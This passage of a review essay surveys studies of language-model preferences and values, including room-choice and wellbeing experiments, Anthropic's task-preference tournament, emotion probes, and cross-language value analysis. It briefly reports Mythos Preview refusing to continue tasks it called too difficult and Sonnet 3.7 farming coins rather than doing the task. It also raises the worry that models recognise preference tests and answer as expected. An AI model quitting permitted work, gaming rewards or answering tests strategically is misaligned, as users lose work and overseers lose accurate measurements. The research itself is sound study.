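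Suppose that in the common-fund game each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.6 tokens per token contributed. If the player ignores equality and the environment, and puts weight a on the partner's payoff and 1 − a on their own, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a > 0.6(1 − a), or when a is above about 0.43. A player with a = 0.5 should contribute, and one with a near 0 should keep everything.

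In the questionnaires, *a* was about 0.5 for all three models, but it was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the questionnaires and substantially lower in the games. Abels and colleagues looked separately at the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for, to check whether limited ability to plan ahead explained the difference. The models still took more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

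The models may have been generous in the questionnaires because they recognised the format and reproduced people's usual answers. But the games also changed who would benefit from the generosity. The prompt told the model the exact rule its partner would follow, such as copying the model's last move. A model could reasonably infer that its partner was a program and that there was no reason to give a program money. Each game also had only one description, so the results don't show how much the model's choices depend on the wording.

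Choices in one game helped predict choices in another. For this test, Abels and colleagues assigned the models 23 personas with different values, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the formula and a model of how planning and random error affect each move in one game, then applied the result unchanged to the others. In most comparisons, it predicted the chosen move at least as accurately as a benchmark that used the persona's assigned values and assumed perfect play.

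Some of this carry-over comes from the personas, because both games used the same instructions. It can't all come from them, since for some values the estimates from one game matched those from another more closely than they matched the instructions. The models apparently departed from their instructions in similar ways in different games. But even an explicit instruction carried over unevenly. The persona told to value only the environment was assigned a weight of 1 on it, and the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the game about avoiding a collective loss but 0.423 in the game about a shared resource.

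## Free choice of tasks and values in real conversations

Biologists often find out what an animal likes by giving it several places to go and watching where it spends its time. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used a similar method on three Claude models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They asked each model what it liked to talk about, then let it move around a virtual building and compared where it went with its answers.

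### Four rooms of letters

Each model was asked 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to discuss. When asked what they would *most* like to talk about, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned toward AI and creativity. The answers changed when the models were invited to talk about anything. Opus 4, for example, often wrote about in-between places and ocean life.

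The building had a hallway and four rooms, each with 20 letters from users. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism of the model. Tagliabue and Dung shuffled the rooms between sessions so that a habit of choosing the first door would not be mistaken for an interest in its contents. Each session began with a tour in which the model saw the opening words of every letter. It could then enter a room, read and answer a letter, return to the hallway or wait.

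Each model had ten sessions with no coins, ten in which rooms charged coins for entry, and ten in which rooms paid coins. For each model, the table shows the share of the letters it read that came from the favourite room. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%.

| | No coins | Rooms charge coins | Rooms pay coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
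| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When there were no coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read more letters about the topics they had named than letters of any other kind, while Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from all four rooms. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that what the models said matched what they did only for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 3.7 may have had a preference too, judging by which room it entered first. The coins appeared only after the fourth letter, so all 30 of a model's sessions started under the same conditions. Sonnet 3.7 went to its favourite room first in 16 of them, when chance would give 7 or 8. Sonnet 4 did so in 26 and Opus 4 in 23. Sonnet 3.7 then spread its reading evenly, and in four of the ten sessions without coins it read exactly two letters from each room. It seems to have treated the task as covering all the rooms fairly, starting with the one it liked.

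The alternatives to the favourite room were coding, chores and insults, so a model that enjoys any open-ended discussion would choose that room whatever the topic. A harder test would fill one room with Opus 4's favourite topics and another with Sonnet 3.7's, and check whether each model chose its own.

### Paying to enter

In the sessions with charges, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter, the coding and repetitive rooms cost 10 each, and the room with criticism cost 2. The model received 200 coins to spend. The sessions with rewards reversed the amounts, so the room with criticism paid 20 coins and the favourite room paid 2.

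Opus 4 still read more letters from its favourite room than from the room with criticism: 6.0 to about 4 when rooms charged, and 3.6 to 3.3 when they paid. Sonnet 4 read nearly equal numbers from each when rooms charged, but more criticism when rooms paid (4.6 letters to 2.5). Sonnet 3.7 favoured the criticism by a wider margin, 5.8 letters to 2.3. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share is high for a room that costs ten times as much as another, because demand for most goods falls roughly in proportion to their price.

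That argument works only if the coins were worth something to the models. Coins could buy only entry to rooms, 200 covered ten visits to the most expensive room, and most sessions ended with more than 120 unspent. A model that ignored both the coins and the topics would also read about 25% of its letters in the favourite room. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they don't know what the coins meant to the models.

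The shares also include letters read before the coins appeared. One Opus 4 session ended with 198 coins, so the model never paid the 20-coin fee, yet four of its 11 letters came from the favourite room. When rooms paid coins, Sonnet 4 read about ten letters per session. An average of 2.5 came from its favourite room, and it could have read all of those before the announcement. Counting only the letters read after the announcement would measure the effect of the coins more accurately.

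Rooms paid on entry, so a model could also collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins per ten-minute session, which takes nearly 60 entries to the best-paid room. Opus 4 did this much less. In one session it wrote that it had to resist accumulating coins, then spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung take such differences as a sign that the letters still influenced some models. But a model can also write about temptation because the scene resembles a story about it. Opus 4 also sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

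### A wellbeing questionnaire with additions

The second experiment used Carol Ryff's standard questionnaire on psychological wellbeing. It has 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, some of which Tagliabue and Dung adapted for an AI system. A model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to a score between 42 and 294, where higher means greater wellbeing. The model received each statement in a separate conversation, so it could not look back at its earlier answers to make them consistent.

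The experiment covers only the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 70B, because many other models refused to answer most of the time. Tagliabue and Dung kept the statements the same but added irrelevant material to the prompt, such as formatting instructions, an unrelated dialogue to rate first, and a request to pretend to dislike cats.

| Average total | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
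|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Answer inside a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower after every word | 199 | 175 | refused | 183 |
| Rate a dialogue first | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Sixteen of the 19 changes were statistically significant. The largest, 43 points for Sonnet 3.7 after the dialogue, amounts to about one point per statement. Repeated runs of the same version varied little, so an experimenter who used only one version would have concluded that each model's wellbeing was very stable. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire doesn't track a single stable state.

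Tagliabue and Dung found that answers were coherent within each version, and they compare the models to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another. But a model could pass their coherence check perfectly by answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement. Its total would be 168, close to what three of the models scored with no addition. These models may have been giving many neutral answers, which Tagliabue and Dung mention as a risk with models trained to express uncertainty. An extra instruction might then have made them less guarded, which would explain why Opus 4's total rose with every addition. Counting the neutral answers in each version would test this explanation.

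The differences between models were more consistent across versions than the totals. Sonnet 3.7 had the highest average in every version it completed, although its lead over Opus 4 almost disappeared in the version with mathematical symbols.

### Choosing among 3,600 tasks

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested task preferences on a much larger scale, using 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 resembled everyday requests for coding, writing or analysis. The other 430 were unusual, and included harmful requests and tasks that let Mythos Preview explore a topic of its choice. In each prompt, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview two tasks, told it that the choice was entirely up to it, and asked it to complete the one it preferred.

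The choices gave each task an Elo score over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, a format from chess that pairs players with similar results. If every task appeared once per round, there were 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of all possible pairs. Another language model rated the tasks on seven qualities, of which helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the scores.

All four models Anthropic compared shared the aversion to harm. Their 20 lowest-rated tasks were mostly requests for help with harassment, sabotage or hacking. In one request, a car dealership employee wants help wrecking a customer's car and making it look like mechanical failure. Such choices are weak evidence of a preference for the other task in the pair, because a model that would refuse to help wreck the car has only one task left to choose.

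The highest-rated tasks varied more between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview leaned toward philosophy and invented worlds. Both also gave high ratings to tasks in which a user faced a serious dilemma.

More capable models had a stronger preference for difficult tasks, and Mythos Preview had the strongest. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 had slightly preferred easier ones. Difficulty ratings correlated closely with ratings of novelty and complexity, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. A follow-up on inventing a language, one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks, supports this. The model liked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much, but was much less interested when the task was reduced to writing a simple vocabulary list. Mythos Preview was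 also the only model with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency.

A model that prefers hard tasks when given a choice may still give up on them. Several people who used Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it had called a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after several exchanges. These reports are anecdotal, but Anthropic thinks they may be more than isolated incidents.

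### Other ways of asking

Anthropic repeated the test with different prompts. In one version, the model read that other agents would complete whatever it left, which removes the worry that an important task will go undone. In another, it chose a task without having to do it. In two more, it picked the task that seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, so for these tasks it made fairly little difference whether the model had to carry out its choice.

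The exception was a prompt asking which task was most helpful, whose scores correlated with Mythos Preview's ordinary preferences at only 0.48. In one pair, the model chose designing an art installation about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, though it described the filter as more useful. This is fairly good evidence that the model isn't simply judging usefulness in every version of the prompt.

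The harmful tasks probably make the preferences look more stable than they are. The model would rank wrecking a car near the bottom under any of the prompts, and agreement on such extremes raises the correlation even if the order of everyday tasks changes a good deal. Correlations for the 3,170 everyday tasks alone would show how stable the preferences among them are.

### Measures of emotion inside the network

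Anthropic also used probes on the networks to estimate how strongly each model represented emotions such as surprise or resignation just before it began its reply to a single task. Higher task scores correlated with higher arousal, meaning more intense emotions of any kind, at 0.35 to 0.43 in the four models. The correlation with valence, how pleasant an emotion is, was weak and changed sign between models (−0.14 to +0.22).

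In Mythos Preview, the emotion most strongly linked with preferred tasks was "awestruck" (+0.50), and the strongest negative link was with "indifferent" (−0.61). In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was near the top of the emotions linked with preferred tasks. Anthropic suggests that preferred tasks engage the models more, without necessarily pleasing them.

The probes could instead be picking up emotion in the request. An owner frightened about a dog's blood tests writes a more emotional message than someone who wants a list sorted, and the models prefer the first kind of task. To separate emotion from preference, Anthropic could write calm and anxious versions of the same request about blood tests and check whether the probe readings and the models' choices change together. Changing the activations directly, as Gilg and colleagues did with Gemma, would show whether these representations affect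 the choice.

### Preferences the developer trained

Anthropic trains its models directly to be helpful and harmless, so two of the three best predictors of task choice reflect deliberate training. A trained preference can still be real and stable. But almost any theory of preference would predict an aversion to harmful tasks after successful training, so finding that aversion doesn't help us choose between theories. The preference for difficulty and agency is more informative because it is less obviously a training target, although training that rewards solving hard problems may have contributed to it.

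The general picture seems to have changed little with later releases. The commentary *Claude Opus 5* describes that model's welfare as broadly similar to that of other recent models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the models Anthropic released in November. Both judgements are about the assessments as a whole, so they are only weak evidence that the preference for difficult tasks has lasted.

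*Claude Opus 5* also raises a worry about the method, because the model seems better than its predecessors at giving the right answers to test questions. If a model recognises a preference test and answers the way a well-adjusted assistant should, it would do so however the question is worded, and its answers would look stable.

### Adding tasks together

An independent researcher ran a smaller version of Anthropic's test on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used ten tasks from Anthropic's 2025 work, five that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and five it had liked least, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models chose tasks but did not carry them out. The researcher turned the choices into ratings with the same kind of logistic formula that Chawla and colleagues used, and fixed "Do nothing" at 0, so a positive rating means that the model would usually choose the task over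 doing nothing.

For both models, the ratings had the same signs whether the model answered freely or had to choose, but their sizes often differed substantially. Some of this difference comes from refusals. When allowed to, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left the ratings of those tasks uncertain. But some ratings differed by more than this uncertainty would explain. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for claims about which tasks a model likes or dislikes than for claims about how much.

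The researcher also offered sequences of two tasks. If ratings measured something like the total appeal of the work, the rating of a poem followed by a monologue should equal the sum of their separate ratings. The sums did correlate with the measured ratings, but Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing, yet rated doing nothing above sequences of those same tasks. This is not necessarily incoherent, since a person can enjoy one slice of cake and not want two. Haiku may also have preferred less work, which only a test with longer and shorter versions of each task would reveal.

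### Values in 300,000 conversations

People normally give a model its task, so in ordinary use it has little free choice of what to do, but it does choose how to respond. When someone asks for an opinion on a business plan, it can encourage, criticise, or warn about the risks. *Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogued more than 3,000 values that Claude models expressed in such replies, drawn from 700,000 anonymised conversations.

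A follow-up in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, condensed the list to 339 broader values and applied it to 309,815 conversations about subjective matters. The sample drew equally on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and on 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. Claude itself labelled which values were present in each conversation. Anthropic then looked for groups of values that tended to appear together, and placed opposing groups at the two ends of four axes:

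| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement and positive framing | Accuracy and precision |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance and explanation | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candor or execution | Openness about uncertainty | A polished, confident result |

Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference, warmth and brevity. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth, and more often warned of risks unprompted or criticised a user's work. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point. These profiles match what users and Anthropic's staff had already said about the models, which suggests that the labels reflect real differences between them.

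The differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If both models' scores follow bell curves of about the same width, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that all four axes together account for only about 15% of the remaining variation.

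Warmth and candor varied most across languages. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most open about its own errors in Dutch, and leaned furthest toward polished results in Indonesian. Anthropic notes that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who want feedback on the same business plan could end up with different ideas of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't know whether uneven training data causes the variation, or how much of it is desirable, since languages differ in their conventions of politeness.

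### What users bring to a conversation

A model's expressed values can differ between languages even if it treats each kind of request the same way in all of them. Suppose Claude is warm in 80% of conversations about personal troubles and 20% of those about taxes, whatever the language. If personal troubles make up 60% of conversations in one language and 20% in another, and the rest are about taxes, Claude will be warm in 56% of conversations in the first language and 32% in the second.

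Anthropic adjusted for this using each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The adjustment depends on how well the labels describe these things. "Personal troubles" could include both users who want comfort and users who want a blunt opinion, and if the mix varies by language, some of the difference will remain. People also choose which model to use. Users who want criticism may pick Opus 4.7 because it has a reputation for being critical, and their requests would make it look even more so.

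The user's values are particularly hard to adjust for because the model can affect them. Someone who gets a severe critique may start asking for evidence and precision, and those requests count as the user's own values. The adjustment would then attribute to the user some of the rigor that the model introduced. Labelling is also a problem because Claude has to recognise warmth in 20 languages, and a phrase that is ordinary politeness in one may look warm by the standards of another.

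Even a perfect adjustment would not separate the model's preferences from its willingness to do what users want. The two conflict when a user asks for something the model resists. *Values in the Wild* reports strong resistance in only 3.0% of conversations, typically where the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. In most other conversations, a model that shared the user's values would look much the same as one that merely went along with them. The most revealing conflicts therefore occur mainly in the area that Anthropic trains most deliberately.

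### Matching the requests

Researchers could remove many of these differences by holding the request constant. They could translate one business plan into all 20 languages, check the translations for tone, and send each version to each of the three models 50 times, always in a fresh conversation. Human judges could then rate the feedback after it is translated into a single language. This would reduce the effect of differing standards of politeness, though translation can itself add or remove warmth.

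If feedback in Hindi were still warmer than feedback in Russian, the cause would have to be the language, not the mix of users. An easier approach would be to search existing conversations for pairs with nearly identical opening messages. The requests would be realistic, but the users who sent them could still differ in ways that show up later.

Matching can't establish that the model prefers to be warm in Hindi, because the model might be guessing what Hindi speakers expect. The same ambiguity arose when models wrote for a vlog or a news article. To reduce the guesswork, the researchers could add that the plan's author has no preference between gentle and blunt feedback. They could then ask for blunt feedback in Hindi and gentle feedback in Russian, and measure how much the replies changed. If the model followed both requests equally well, its warmth in Hindi would look more like a default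 that users can easily change than a stable value.
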